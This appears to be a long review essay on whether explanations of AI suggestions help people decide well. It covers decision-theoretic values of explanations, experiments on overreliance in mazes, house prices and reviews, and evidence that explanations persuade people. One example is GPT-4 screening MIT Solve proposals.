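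In *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty* (2026), participants navigated maps they could see only in part. They took shorter paths with an explanation than without one, and shorter still with explanations that the researchers' model had ranked as better. These explanations guided people through a map and did not trace an AI's suggestion to input attributes, so the study supports only the general point that explanations are useful to people who lack some of the relevant information.

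A user can also have private information that the system lacks, like the officer who knew that the applicant's steady job had ended last week. An ideal officer would combine this information with the file even without a trace, but a real one may need the trace to see that it matters.

The second assumption is harder to repair. Suppose an officer sees both attributes but wrongly believes that a steady job is as good a sign as a high income. She lends to the same three kinds of applicant as the system and earns $150. When the explanation gives the job as the main reason, it matches her mistaken belief, so she changes nothing. Now suppose she instead wrongly thinks that applicants with only a high income are a bad risk. She lends only to applicants with both attributes and earns $175. From the explanation, she can see where she and the system differ, but not which of them is right. She will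 gain if she adopts the system's weight for income, but lose if she adopts its weight for a job.

Hullman and colleagues describe a "misinformed" user who may accept the beliefs that an explanation implies unless they plainly contradict what she knows. This helps her when the system's beliefs are closer to the truth than hers. Accepting beliefs this way is quite unlike the careful comparison that the information-processing view describes, but the paper's formal model allows for both.

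The third assumption is that thinking takes no time or effort. Three years of bank transactions contain everything that a one-line summary of missed payments contains, so the summary is a garbling of them. But an officer with ten minutes will decide better with the summary. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) makes this point mathematically. In standard information theory, processing a signal cannot increase the information it carries about something else. The paper defines information relative to what a given observer can compute, and under this definition processing can create it. An attribution could be useful for this reason, since few people can work out in their heads how thirty attributes combine.

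Hullman and colleagues also consider a "misoptimising" user, who has the right beliefs but doesn't always choose the best action, perhaps because she lacks time. In their sketch, she uses the explanation to judge how likely the suggestion is to be right, by checking whether the attributes it emphasises fit her own understanding. She then weighs the two answers accordingly:

final answer = own answer × P(suggestion wrong) + suggestion × P(suggestion right)

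If a user values a house at $200,000, the system's estimate is $240,000 and she thinks the system is 75% likely to be right, she settles on $230,000. This example expresses the tracing theory in terms of decision theory. It also shows a weak point, since the theory depends entirely on how well the fit between the explanation and her understanding predicts whether the suggestion is right.

According to Hullman and colleagues, a user with no understanding of the task can benefit only from an explanation that bears directly on the answer, such as the probability that the suggestion is correct. Others have argued that all users need explanations that let them verify the suggestion. This dispute belongs to the cost-benefit view.

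### The three values of an explanation

Experiments often find that an explanation made little difference to people's decisions. This could mean that the explanation was poor, that people ignored it, or that even a good explanation could not have helped. Hullman and colleagues define three quantities to distinguish these cases.

The theoretic value is the most that information about the individual case could add for an ideal user. It compares her expected utility when she sees the attributes with her expected utility when she knows only how common each outcome is:

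theoretic value = R(X) − R(∅)

In the loan example, this is $275. The formula doesn't include the explanation Z, because an explanation can at best help someone use what is already in X. Hullman's *Interpretability research already has a framework for actionability. It's called decision theory* says that the upper bound depends on the task, not the method. A better attribution algorithm therefore can't raise it.

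The human-complementary value allows for what people already know. It is the most an ideal user could gain from the attributes if she already had people's own answers, written H:

human-complementary value = R(H, X) − R(H)

Suppose the bank's officers ignore income and lend to everyone with a steady job, which earns $50 per applicant. An ideal user who saw only their decisions could earn at most $50, but one who also saw the attributes could earn $275, so the human-complementary value is $225. If the officers already lent to exactly the applicants with a good income, the human-complementary value would be zero. The theoretic value would still be $275, but no explanation of the file could improve the officers' decisions.

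Experiments measure the behavioural value, which is the change in people's average result when they get the explanation in addition to everything else. If the officers earn $150 with the suggestion alone and $190 with the suggestion and the explanation, the behavioural value is $40. It can be negative. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than someone who ignores the individual case. Officers who lost $200 per applicant by lending to everyone without the explanation, and earned $275 with it, would have gained $475.

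*Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a blog post by Hullman, recommends checking the first two values before running any experiment on people, and then judging the behavioural value against them. For instance, the original paper calculates the values for estimating house prices from the year of construction, the number of bedrooms and the building material. These attributes reduce an ideal user's average error by 24.2 percentage points. If the ideal user already has people's own estimates, the attributes reduce the error by only 9 points, which is the most an explanation could contribute.

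The human-complementary value assumes that people's answers reflect everything they know. This is reasonable for price estimates, but a yes-or-no answer reveals very little of what a person knows. An officer who refuses a loan may have nearly approved it or had no doubts, and the calculation treats both refusals alike. It may therefore count information she already had as something the attributes added.

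All three values also depend on the utility function, which is often open to dispute. Doctors, for example, may weigh a missed disease differently in younger and older patients. When the right weighting is unclear, Hullman and colleagues calculate the theoretic value for a family of utility functions, which differ in how sure one must be before acting, and report the lowest value. They accept that the method cannot be applied to some decisions. For example, past data may be a poor guide to whether an unusual start-up will succeed, and without relevant data no one can say what an ideal investor would have done.

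### A test with house prices

Guo and colleagues tested whether the human-complementary value predicts how much people gain from an AI. They asked 421 people in the United States to estimate the prices of houses in Ames, Iowa, first alone and then with an AI's estimate. Participants saw six attributes of each house, but the researchers disguised two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of materials and finish, as "Feature X" and "Feature Y". One AI used all six attributes and the other used only the four that people could understand. The researchers added noise to the first AI's inputs so that the two AIs were about equally accurate.

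The first AI had more than twice the human-complementary value of the second, 4.61 percentage points of error compared with 2.00. People gained more from it, as predicted, but only slightly. It reduced their average error by 6.24 points, compared with 5.96 for the second. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason to expect such shortfalls. It defines the value of a signal by its best possible use, but notes that people may misread an AI's advice or give it too much or too little weight.

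The experiment also compared participants who saw only the AI's estimate, participants who also saw SHAP attributions in dollars, and participants who saw those attributions with certain attributes highlighted. To choose the highlights, the researchers applied the Shapley formula to the value of the AI's information for someone who already had people's own estimates, rather than to the AI's output. The highlighted attributes were those that gave the AI's estimate useful information missing from people's estimates.

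With the first AI, the attributions alone made almost no difference, as error fell by 5.88 points with them and by 5.96 without them. With the highlights, it fell by 6.94 points. With the second AI, which offered little that people didn't already know, error fell by only 5.31 points with the highlights, less than that AI's average reduction across the three displays.

This is good evidence that an explanation works better when it points to what the user is missing, as the rational-choice view predicts. Whether participants analysed the houses for themselves is less clear. They couldn't know what "Feature X" was, so they could hardly have judged whether the AI had weighed it properly. They probably accepted the AI's estimate more readily when they saw that it was based on something they couldn't assess, which was sensible here because the AI knew more about it than they did. The researchers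 built this advantage into the task and describe the experiment as a proof of concept.

### Two earlier experiments, reanalysed

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2026, conference version) applies the three values to data from two well-known experiments that had reached different conclusions about explanations.

Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid workers. Each group had 80 participants, who each judged 20 reviews. The group without help was right 51.1% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The AI was right 87% of the time, and the group that saw its answer was right 61.9% of the time. Other groups saw the answer with an explanation. One saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the largest weights in the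 AI's calculation. Another saw two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake. A third saw a heatmap that shaded words chosen at random.

In the reanalysis, the behavioural value of the real heatmaps was 0.10, or ten percentage points of accuracy over the AI's answer alone. It was 0.08 for the similar reviews and 0.07 for the random heatmaps.

In the second experiment, from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) asked people whether reviews of beers and books were mostly positive or negative. They chose 50 beer reviews and 50 book reviews so that the AI was right on 84% of each set, close to people's accuracy without help. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its answer and its stated confidence, and some groups also saw highlighted words or phrases. On beer reviews, people were right 82% of the time alone, 89% with the answer and confidence, and 88% when they also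 saw the words behind the answer highlighted. In the reanalysis, the explanations had a behavioural value of about zero in this task.

It also finds a low human-complementary value. People can already tell whether a beer review is favourable, so their own answers reflect most of the information an explanation could help them get from the text. If the researchers had calculated this value beforehand, they would have had little reason to expect a gain from explanations.

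This account of the difference between the two experiments is plausible, but it was proposed after the results were known and rests on two tasks. The experiments also differed in what people saw without an explanation. Bansal and colleagues showed everyone the AI's confidence, which already gives some indication of when to doubt it, whereas Lai and Tan's comparison group saw only the AI's answer. This may be partly why explanations had more to add in Lai and Tan's experiment.

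The incentives differed too. Bansal and colleagues paid a bonus for each correct answer, and another to anyone whose accuracy passed 90% or 95%. Participants were certain to miss the second bonus if they always followed the AI, so they had a reason to take risks that average accuracy does not reward. Hullman warns against this kind of mismatch, where researchers give people one decision problem and score them on another.

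Estimating the values for written reviews is also difficult because no two reviews are alike. An "ideal user" who had learned the right answer to every review in the data would score 100% without having learned anything general. Hullman and colleagues therefore group similar reviews and treat each group as a single signal. They accept a grouping only if the ideal user's score barely drops on reviews held back from the calculation. However, the participants had read the original reviews, which contain more information than the groups do, so Hullman and colleagues warn that the estimated ceiling may not be a true ceiling for them.

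A low human-complementary value can explain why overall accuracy didn't rise, but it doesn't fully explain how people's answers changed. On beer reviews, showing the words behind the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. A large margin for improvement doesn't guarantee a gain either. Bansal and colleagues also used law-school admission questions, on which the AI was right 65% of the time and people alone 67% in a pilot. These questions contain all the information needed to answer them, so an ideal reasoner would get them all right. Yet adding explanations that one of the researchers wrote, based on a preparation book, didn't significantly improve accuracy over showing only the AI's answer and confidence.

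### What random heatmaps imply for tracing

A random heatmap contains no information about how the AI reached its answer, so people can't trace anything with it. Yet it produced a gain of 0.07, compared with 0.10 for the real heatmap. Without the random version, the whole gain from the real heatmap would have looked like an effect of tracing, when most of it arose without tracing.

The likely reason is that people followed the AI more often. If the AI is right 87% of the time, a participant who follows it on a typical review instead of rejecting its answer raises her chance of being right from 13% to 87%. Doing this on ten more reviews out of a hundred raises her accuracy by 7.4 points.

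People followed the AI's answer more often with real heatmaps (78.7% of cases) than with random ones (73.4%), a difference well beyond chance. Lai and Tan take this as a sign that people can draw useful information from the AI's weights, beyond a placebo effect. But by the same arithmetic, following the AI 5.3 percentage points more often, regardless of whether it was right, would add about 3.9 points of accuracy. The actual difference in accuracy between real and random heatmaps was about three points, so greater acceptance is enough to account for all of it.

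With real heatmaps, people's accuracy was 72.5%, and they followed the AI in 78.7% of cases. Together, these figures imply that they rejected about 26% of its wrong answers and 21% of its correct ones. If they had been using the highlighted words to catch mistakes, the gap should have been much wider. Lai and Tan's own tests support this, since people followed correct answers significantly more often than wrong ones with random heatmaps, but not with real ones.

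These results count against using the ten-point gain as evidence for the tracing theory. They are weaker evidence against the theory itself, because the task was a poor test of it. People who guess at random when they judge alone have no sound view of which words mark a fake review, so they can't take the second step of the five-step chain, comparing the AI's weights with their own. The heatmap also shaded words by the size of their weight without showing whether each word counted towards "genuine" or "fake".

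People who saw highlights or a heatmap but not the AI's answer did slightly but significantly better than those who had no help, a small sign that the highlighted words carried some information. Lai and Tan suspect that the three practice reviews made this possible. One participant noticed that the fake practice review contained many highlighted uses of "my", and looked for the same pattern afterwards. Here the highlights seem to have taught people something about the task, which is one way a garbling can help a user who falls short of the ideal. A fairer test of tracing would use a task people already know something about, and would still include a random explanation for comparison.

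## The cost-benefit view: people check a suggestion when checking pays

On the cost-benefit view, people weigh the effort of checking a suggestion against what they expect to gain from it, often without noticing. The rational-choice view instead assumes an ideal user who takes in every explanation because thinking takes her no effort. But a loan officer with forty files on her desk has to choose which scores to check. If she accepts a bad score, she may have been able to understand the explanation but not found it worth her time.

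### Effort against accuracy

John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson developed this idea in the 1980s. They treated each way of making a decision as a strategy with an expected accuracy and a required effort, which they measured by counting elementary mental steps, such as reading a figure or comparing two totals. Suppose an officer can fund one of three applicants and has six facts about each. To weigh everything, she reads 18 figures, multiplies each by a weight, adds up three totals and compares them, which takes 53 steps. Looking only at income and picking the highest takes five. In computer simulations, such shortcuts were sometimes nearly as accurate as full weighing. A person who switches strategies as the task changes may therefore be using her effort sensibly.

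Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, apply the idea to AI suggestions. They contrast relying on the AI, which takes almost no effort, with engaging with the task, either by solving it alone or by verifying the suggestion. They also cite older work on computer-based decision aids, in which people used a strategy more often once an aid had made it easier. Similarly, an explanation that makes verification easier should lead people to verify more often.

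### A rule for when to check

Suppose the officer will accept a score unless she checks it. Let e be the probability that the score is wrong, d the chance that checking fixes a wrong score, f the chance that checking makes her spoil a right one, L the loss from a wrong decision, and c the cost of checking. Checking pays when

e × d × L − (1 − e) × f × L > c

Suppose, using invented numbers, that e = 0.2, d = 0.5, f = 0.05 and L = 10. If she checks every score, she corrects errors in 10% of cases and changes right scores to wrong ones in 4%, so her accuracy rises from 80% to 86%. At a loss of 10 per error, that gain is worth 0.6 per case.

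| Situation | e | d | f | c | Gain before cost | Does checking pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score alone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 | No |
| Explanation makes checking easier | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Yes |
| Same explanation, more reliable system | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.4 | −0.225 | No, even if free |
| Explanation that settles the answer, more reliable system | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.5 | Yes |

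With d and f as in the first three rows, checking makes decisions worse whenever fewer than one score in eleven is wrong. In that case, an explanation that only makes checking easier can't help, because it would have to make the check more accurate.

An explanation can also raise e in a particular case, as when the officer sees a large weight on a job that she knows has ended. But she has to read the explanation to notice this, and reading takes effort too. Her decision to check also depends on how often she believes the system errs. If she thinks it errs in 5% of cases when it errs in 20%, she will leave scores unchecked that she ought to check.

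When c is 1, she does best to accept every score, even though a fifth of them are wrong. The usual measure would count this as complete overreliance. Fok and Weld (*In Search of Verifiability*, 2023) also reject that measure. They would instead ask whether she follows the AI when she can expect it to do better than she would, but the rule above also counts her effort.

### The maze experiments

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants saw a maze with four possible exits and had to find the true one. The mazes measured 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people had managed alone in pilot studies. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the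 path ran through a wall, so anyone who followed it closely would find the mistake.

Without explanations, people followed more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. The account predicts this because larger mazes take longer to check. The highlighted path made no clear difference in small mazes, where people could easily find the exit themselves, but it reduced overreliance in large ones. In a second study, people received the path in words ("left, up, right"), which they had to match to the maze step by step. These written directions worked no better than no explanation.

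| Comparison | Estimated reduction in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted path instead of none, small mazes | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Highlighted path instead of none, medium mazes | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Highlighted path instead of none, large mazes | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, medium mazes | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Highlighted path instead of written directions, large mazes | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
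| Bonus of 50 cents instead of 1 cent, large mazes | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

The estimates are coefficients from a statistical model and appear to be log-odds. If so, 1.74 means that the odds of following a wrong suggestion fell to less than a fifth of their previous level. In large mazes, the highlighted path also raised accuracy. In a small exploratory study, the highlighted path turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

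Someone who holds the information-processing view could also have predicted most of these results, because a path that turns blue at a wall draws attention to the error. The 50-cent bonus for each correct answer is better evidence that people choose whether to check. People followed fewer wrong suggestions when offered the bonus, although it changed nothing on the screen and didn't make them better at mazes.

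The last study measured how many credits participants would give up for an explanation. They chose repeatedly between earning 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion and earning fewer credits for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller offer rose or fell depending on their choices. Participants gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for written directions, and about 17 more for a highlighted path in a medium maze than in a small one. In a medium maze, 19 credits were worth about two cents, so the study measured preferences over very small sums.

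The researchers had earlier planned two studies in which people answered questions about Wikipedia text, reading one paragraph in the easy version and five in the hard one. They stopped early because no large effect appeared. They think that five paragraphs took hardly more effort than one, and many participants did report skimming. They also suggest that the medium mazes may not have been hard enough for highlights to help. Both reasons are plausible, but the account has a weakness. Unless researchers measure effort separately, they can explain any null result afterwards by saying that the task was too easy or the AI's explanation too hard. The pricing study was a step towards measuring effort separately.

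On this account, explanations have so often failed elsewhere because they did too little to reduce the work of checking. In the law-school questions that Bansal and colleagues used, following the written argument for an answer took about as much work as answering the question. Doctors may face a similar problem. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians had no time for attributions on individual patients and asked for evidence that the tool had been clinically validated. Clinicians can review such evidence once and use it for many patients, but they have to read a new attribution for each patient.

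### Does an explanation have to make the answer verifiable?

Unlike most explanations, a highlighted path through a maze proves the answer. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help people and AI systems achieve complementary performance only to the extent that the explanations let the user verify the suggestion. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. For example, a computer may have to search for a very long time to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match, but anyone can check a finished map border by border.

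Verifiable explanations can make even a poor system useful. In one example, a person who is right 80% of the time works with an AI that is right only 10% of the time, on images with a thousand possible labels. If the explanations always show her whether the AI is right, she accepts its correct answers and works out the rest herself. Her expected accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%, which is better than either alone.

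Attributions rarely allow this kind of check. Fok and Weld describe a film review that praises the special effects but ends by calling the film terrible. An AI that rates the review as positive can highlight the praise, but those highlights don't show the reader the verdict at the end. Highlighting works much better when the question is where Albert Einstein was born, because one marked sentence from a trusted source answers it. A suggestion can also be right even though its stated reason is bad. A user who notices the bad reason may reject the correct answer, and at best she has to solve the case from scratch and saves no time.

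For many decisions, no explanation could prove the answer. For example, nobody can verify today that a borrower will repay over the next five years. Where proof is possible, the explanation doesn't have to be a trace, which directly challenges the tracing theory. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness, because a justification written after the fact can still show that the answer is right.

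In support, Fok and Weld tabulate 29 results from earlier experiments. In 21, the explanations did not allow verification and the people and the AI did not achieve complementary performance. In three more, they achieved it without verifiable explanations, but also when people saw only the AI's suggestion and confidence. In the remaining five, including the mazes and two question-answering tasks, the explanations allowed verification and the people and the AI achieved complementary performance. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld judged for themselves which explanations allowed verification, in studies whose results were already public. The verifiable explanations also came mostly with questions that have a definite answer a person can recognise, so the table doesn't show whether the explanation or the task made the difference.

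Guo and colleagues, in their paper on the value of explanations, reply that an explanation can be useful without revealing the answer. Their example is a statement of how accurate the AI is overall. It is the same for every case and so can't verify any particular suggestion, but if it shows that the AI is unreliable, it can lead people to make better use of what they know themselves. In the checking rule, it corrects the user's estimate of e. They also split the theoretic value of an explanation into two parts:

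R(X) − R(∅) = [R(Z) − R(∅)] + [R(X) − R(Z)]

The first bracket is what an ideal user could gain from the explanation Z alone, and the second is what she could still gain from the attributes X. In an example with chest X-rays, four common kinds of explanation alone provided little of the total possible gain, so most of it had to come from reading the patient's data better. An explanation might help the user do that without proving anything.

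In the previous section's bank example, the explanation was worth $125 per applicant to an ideal loan officer, although it did not verify that anyone would default. Fok and Weld could answer that it partly verified the suggestion, because they place explanations on a spectrum and say that an explanation only has to make checking sufficiently easier. But if "verify" covers any change in how likely the suggestion is to be right, their claim is almost true by definition, at least for yes-or-no decisions. If "verify" means settling the answer, the claim is false for the ideal loan officer, though it may describe real users well. The table supports the claim as a rule of thumb about what has worked so far.

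That rule of thumb is discouraging for attributions. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos said that developers have few techniques that make an answer much easier to verify than to work out by hand, and added, "Maybe we need to build some."

### Explanations that people would rather not see

Reading an explanation has drawbacks besides the effort it takes. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as loan officers for a private US lender and made decisions about real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers low risk and the other high risk. According to the HBS AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, roughly 80% of participants chose to see the risk scores, but only about 45% chose to see an explanation when offered one.

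Participants who earned more if the borrowers repaid were keener to see the AI's prediction, but they also skipped the explanation more often, especially when they had heard that it might involve race and gender. The difference in skipping was about ten percentage points in a condition that drew attention to fairness audits, and it almost disappeared when arbitrary details replaced the demographic ones. Participants who learned from an explanation that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers became more likely to override its profitable recommendation. Those with a bonus at stake therefore had a reason to avoid the explanation, since they might have had to choose between earning the bonus and doing what they thought was right.

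In the loan experiment, a financial reward made people examine the AI's reasoning less, whereas the maze bonus made them rely on the AI less. These results are consistent because people earned the maze bonus by avoiding the AI's mistakes, while following the AI's advice was the profitable choice in the loan experiment. A bonus for repayment will therefore do little to make a bank's officers look for bias in a score.

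A second experiment removed the moral conflict and found that people also misjudge what an explanation is worth. Participants predicted whether a borrower had repaid a loan, after an AI had labelled the borrower high risk. Under the registered design (Chan, 2025, *Value of AI Explanations*), they could bid for a one-line explanation that named the main attribute behind the label. They bid once without further information, and again after reading a private note that the borrower had spent a two-year employment gap on an accredited training programme. In the AI's training data, such gaps usually meant that someone had lost a job.

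The note made the explanation more valuable. It gave participants grounds to doubt the label only if the gap was the main reason for the label, and they needed the explanation to tell whether it was. Yet their bids for it fell by 25.6% after they read the note. Bids rose only when participants were guided through this reasoning, and then by 23.7%. Everyone bid in the same order, so fading curiosity might explain some of the fall, but it can't explain why guidance reversed it.

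This is a serious problem for the strong form of the cost-benefit view, in which people check whenever checking is worth the effort. Like the loan officer who knows that an applicant's steady job ended last week, the participants were in the situation where a trace should be most useful, but what they knew led them to value the explanation less. People may weigh costs against benefits and still badly misjudge the benefits.

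### Rewards and wrong advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) further test how much rewards can do. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could decline to answer any question. The researchers chose questions that their AI almost always got wrong. The AI gave no explanations, so the experiments bear on the choice to rely on its advice and not on tracing.

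In three of the experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the first two, participants could choose when to ask for advice, and those with money at stake asked less often. They asked on an average of 4.93 out of six questions in the first experiment, compared with 5.44 for the other participants, and 4.53 compared with 5.27 in the second. Participants with money at stake were also more accurate in all three experiments.

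| Experiment | Correct with AI, no reward | Correct with AI, reward | Correct without AI, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice on request | 10% | 17% | 33% |
| Advice on request, reminder of the reward at each question | 11% | 16% | 27% |
| Advice always shown, reminder of the reward at each question | 7% | 14% | 27% |

In the last experiment, everyone had to see the advice, so at least some of the gain came from people rejecting it. The researchers did not record whether participants looked answers up elsewhere, so participants may have checked more or just trusted their own memories.

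The direction of the effect fits the cost-benefit view, but its size fits only if people didn't know how bad the advice was. In the first of the three experiments, participants with AI advice and a reward declined only 2% of the questions. They answered 17% correctly and about 81% incorrectly, losing more than six cents per question on average, although declining would have cost them nothing. They probably didn't know how bad the advice was. In the same experiment, average confidence without a reward was 75.9 out of 100 for people with AI and 29.6 for people without it, and the reward did not significantly lower confidence among those with AI. In the checking rule, a reward raises L, but someone who believes that e is close to zero still expects to gain little from checking.

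### Why better systems are harder to supervise

As AI systems improve, people have less reason to check them. In research described by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon argue that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as an AI becomes more reliable, because they spend nearly all their effort checking output that is correct. An organisation may then reasonably decide to let the AI work alone and accept occasional failures, or even to use a less reliable AI that keeps people attentive.

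Under the checking rule, the cost of fixing each error rises quickly as wrong suggestions become rarer. If a check costs 0.4 and fixes half of the errors, each error fixed costs 4 when 20% of suggestions are wrong, 16 when 5% are wrong and 80 when 1% are wrong. Counting the right answers that checking spoils would raise these costs further. In a related field experiment with recruiters, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua tested what happens as the quality of AI assistance rises. The HBS AI Institute concludes from it that the joint performance of people and AI may not keep pace with the AI's accuracy.

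Bastani and Cachon's research suggests that organisations do better with an AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others, because people then know which tasks to check. A good trace might likewise show people which cases to check. Suppose a system is wrong in 5% of cases, and something in the explanation looks odd in 10% of cases. If 40% of those odd-looking cases are wrong, checking one gains 0.4 × 0.5 × 10 − 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 1.7, which is worth doing even at a cost of 1. But the officer has to read every explanation to find the odd ones, and her net gain from the checks is only 0.1 × (1.7 − 1) = 0.07 per case. If the cost of reading an explanation is higher than that, she is better off ignoring them all.

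## The persuasion view: explanations work as cues to accept

On the cost-benefit view, a loan officer who accepts a score unchecked has decided, at least roughly, that checking isn't worth her time. On the persuasion view, the explanation is one of her reasons for not checking. She takes the fact that the score comes with a reason, and that the reason reads well, as signs that the score is right. The explanation should have prompted her to check the applicant's file, but it reassures her enough that she doesn't. If explanations generally work like this, they will lead people to follow more suggestions, both correct and incorrect, so agreement with correct suggestions will rise and error recovery will fall.

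### Arguments and cues

The view draws on two models of persuasion from the 1980s. In Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, "elaboration" means thinking about the arguments in a message. People who are motivated and able to do this take the central route, where their response depends on how good the arguments are. Other people take the peripheral route and rely on cues, such as who is speaking or how many arguments there are. In a 1981 experiment, Petty, Cacioppo and a colleague played students a recorded case for a compulsory final exam. Students who thought the exam might start the next year responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to whether the case came from a national commission or a high-school class.

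Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model also distinguishes examining a message from applying rules of thumb to it, such as "experts are usually right" or "a long argument is a strong one". In her model, people can do both at once, and they stop examining when they feel as confident as the decision requires. Suppose a loan officer wants to be 80% sure before she signs. The bare score leaves her only 70% sure, so she opens the file. If a fluent paragraph had brought her to 85%, she would have signed without opening it, even if the paragraph contained nothing she could check. In the checking rule from the cost-benefit view, the paragraph lowers her estimate of e, the chance that the score is wrong. This fits well with Gönül and colleagues' forecasting experiment, in which long and confident explanations increased acceptance.

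Going by such cues isn't foolish. A good reason is evidence for an answer if right answers come with good reasons more often than wrong ones do:

odds that the answer is right, given a good reason = odds before × P(good reason | right) / P(good reason | wrong)

Suppose a colleague is right 70% of the time and can give a good reason for 90% of his right answers but only half of his wrong ones. When he gives a good reason, the chance that he is right rises from 70% to 81%. If a language model is also right 70% of the time but writes an equally good-sounding reason for every answer, the chance stays at 70%. The persuasion view holds that people who read the model's reason still become more confident in its answer, as they would with the colleague.

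### Reasons without information

If people respond to the mere presence of a reason, an empty one should also work. In 1978, Ellen Langer, Arthur Blank and Benzion Chanowitz tested this at a photocopier, where an experimenter asked people in line to let her go first. When she had five pages, 60% agreed to the bare request and 94% agreed when she added that she was in a rush. When she instead added "because I have to make copies", which explained nothing because everyone in line had to make copies, 93% agreed. With twenty pages, 24% agreed whether or not she gave the empty reason, and 42% agreed when she said she was in a rush. People apparently considered what the reason said once the favour was large enough to matter, as both models would predict.

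Langer and her colleagues called the empty reason "placebic", and researchers have since tested placebic explanations of AI suggestions. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) describes mixed results. In one study, placebic explanations strongly increased agreement with an AI's classifications. In another, they increased trust only when people thought a human had written them, and in a third they made human moderators seem less biased but not AI moderators. So an empty reason can be less persuasive when it seems to come from a machine. In the paper's own experiment with chess puzzles, people scored significantly better on tests after informative explanations than after placebic ones, so the content mattered for learning. Lai and Tan's random heatmaps, which did raise accuracy, were another kind of placebic explanation.

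An explanation can also leave people falsely believing they understand. In 2002, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, then to write out how the devices worked. After trying, people rated their understanding lower. Rozenblit and Keil called the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. Someone who reads an explanation never has to produce one. The loan officer can follow every sentence about an applicant and feel she knows why he scored 80, yet be unable to say what would have lowered his score to 60.

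Distrust can lead people to check the evidence. One participant in a fact-checking experiment, reported in *Show me the evidence* (2026), wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Participants who trusted the AI more tended to use the evidence less (a modest correlation of −0.29).

An explanation format that persuades one group of users may fail with another. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people without AI experience were the easiest to mislead with text. When the AI was wrong, they switched to its answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with AI experience. Bar charts misled the experienced group most, at 59.0%, perhaps because a chart looks authoritative to people who are used to reading charts.

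### The MIT Solve experiment

The best-known evidence for the persuasion view comes from MIT Solve, a programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that supports start-ups working on social problems. It receives thousands of applications a year, and its staff screen out roughly half before outside judges see the rest. *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the 2024 version of a study by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes an experiment with 228 screeners and 48 proposals chosen at random from the 531 submitted to that year's health equity challenge. Of the screeners, 72 were experts, meaning MIT Solve staff, reviewers and affiliates. The other 156 were business undergraduates and members of a leadership programme for students and recent graduates.

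Screeners had to pass or fail each proposal on five criteria. MIT Solve's staff considered three objective: whether the proposal had at least a prototype, addressed the challenge question, and used technology. They considered the other two subjective: whether the application was complete, appropriate and intelligible, and whether it was good enough to deserve an outside reviewer's time.

GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, assessed every proposal on each criterion separately, after seeing examples of passes and failures from the previous year. For each criterion it wrote its reasoning, a short rationale and a percentage chance of passing. The researchers counted anything under 75% as a fail. They call this threshold somewhat arbitrary, and chose it because MIT Solve wanted to screen out more than half of the proposals. With this threshold, GPT-4 suggested passing 20 proposals and rejecting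 28. If it rated a proposal 70% likely to meet a criterion, screeners saw only a fail.

Each screener worked under two of three conditions: no AI suggestion, GPT-4's suggestion alone, or the suggestion with a narrative explanation for each criterion. Together they made 3,002 decisions, so about 21 people judged each proposal under each condition. The table shows how often their decisions matched GPT-4's.

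| Decisions that matched GPT-4's | No AI suggestion | Suggestion only | Suggestion and narrative |
|---|---|---|---|
| All proposals | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| Proposals GPT-4 would reject | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |
| Proposals GPT-4 would pass | 78% | 88% | 88% |

People in the first column never saw GPT-4's suggestion, so their figures show how often they happened to agree with it. The suggestion alone raised agreement by 19 percentage points, and the narrative added only two more. The narrative affected only rejections. When GPT-4 rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, screeners followed the suggestion 12 points more often with a narrative than without, but the narrative made no significant difference when the criteria were objective. The effects were similar for experts and non-experts.

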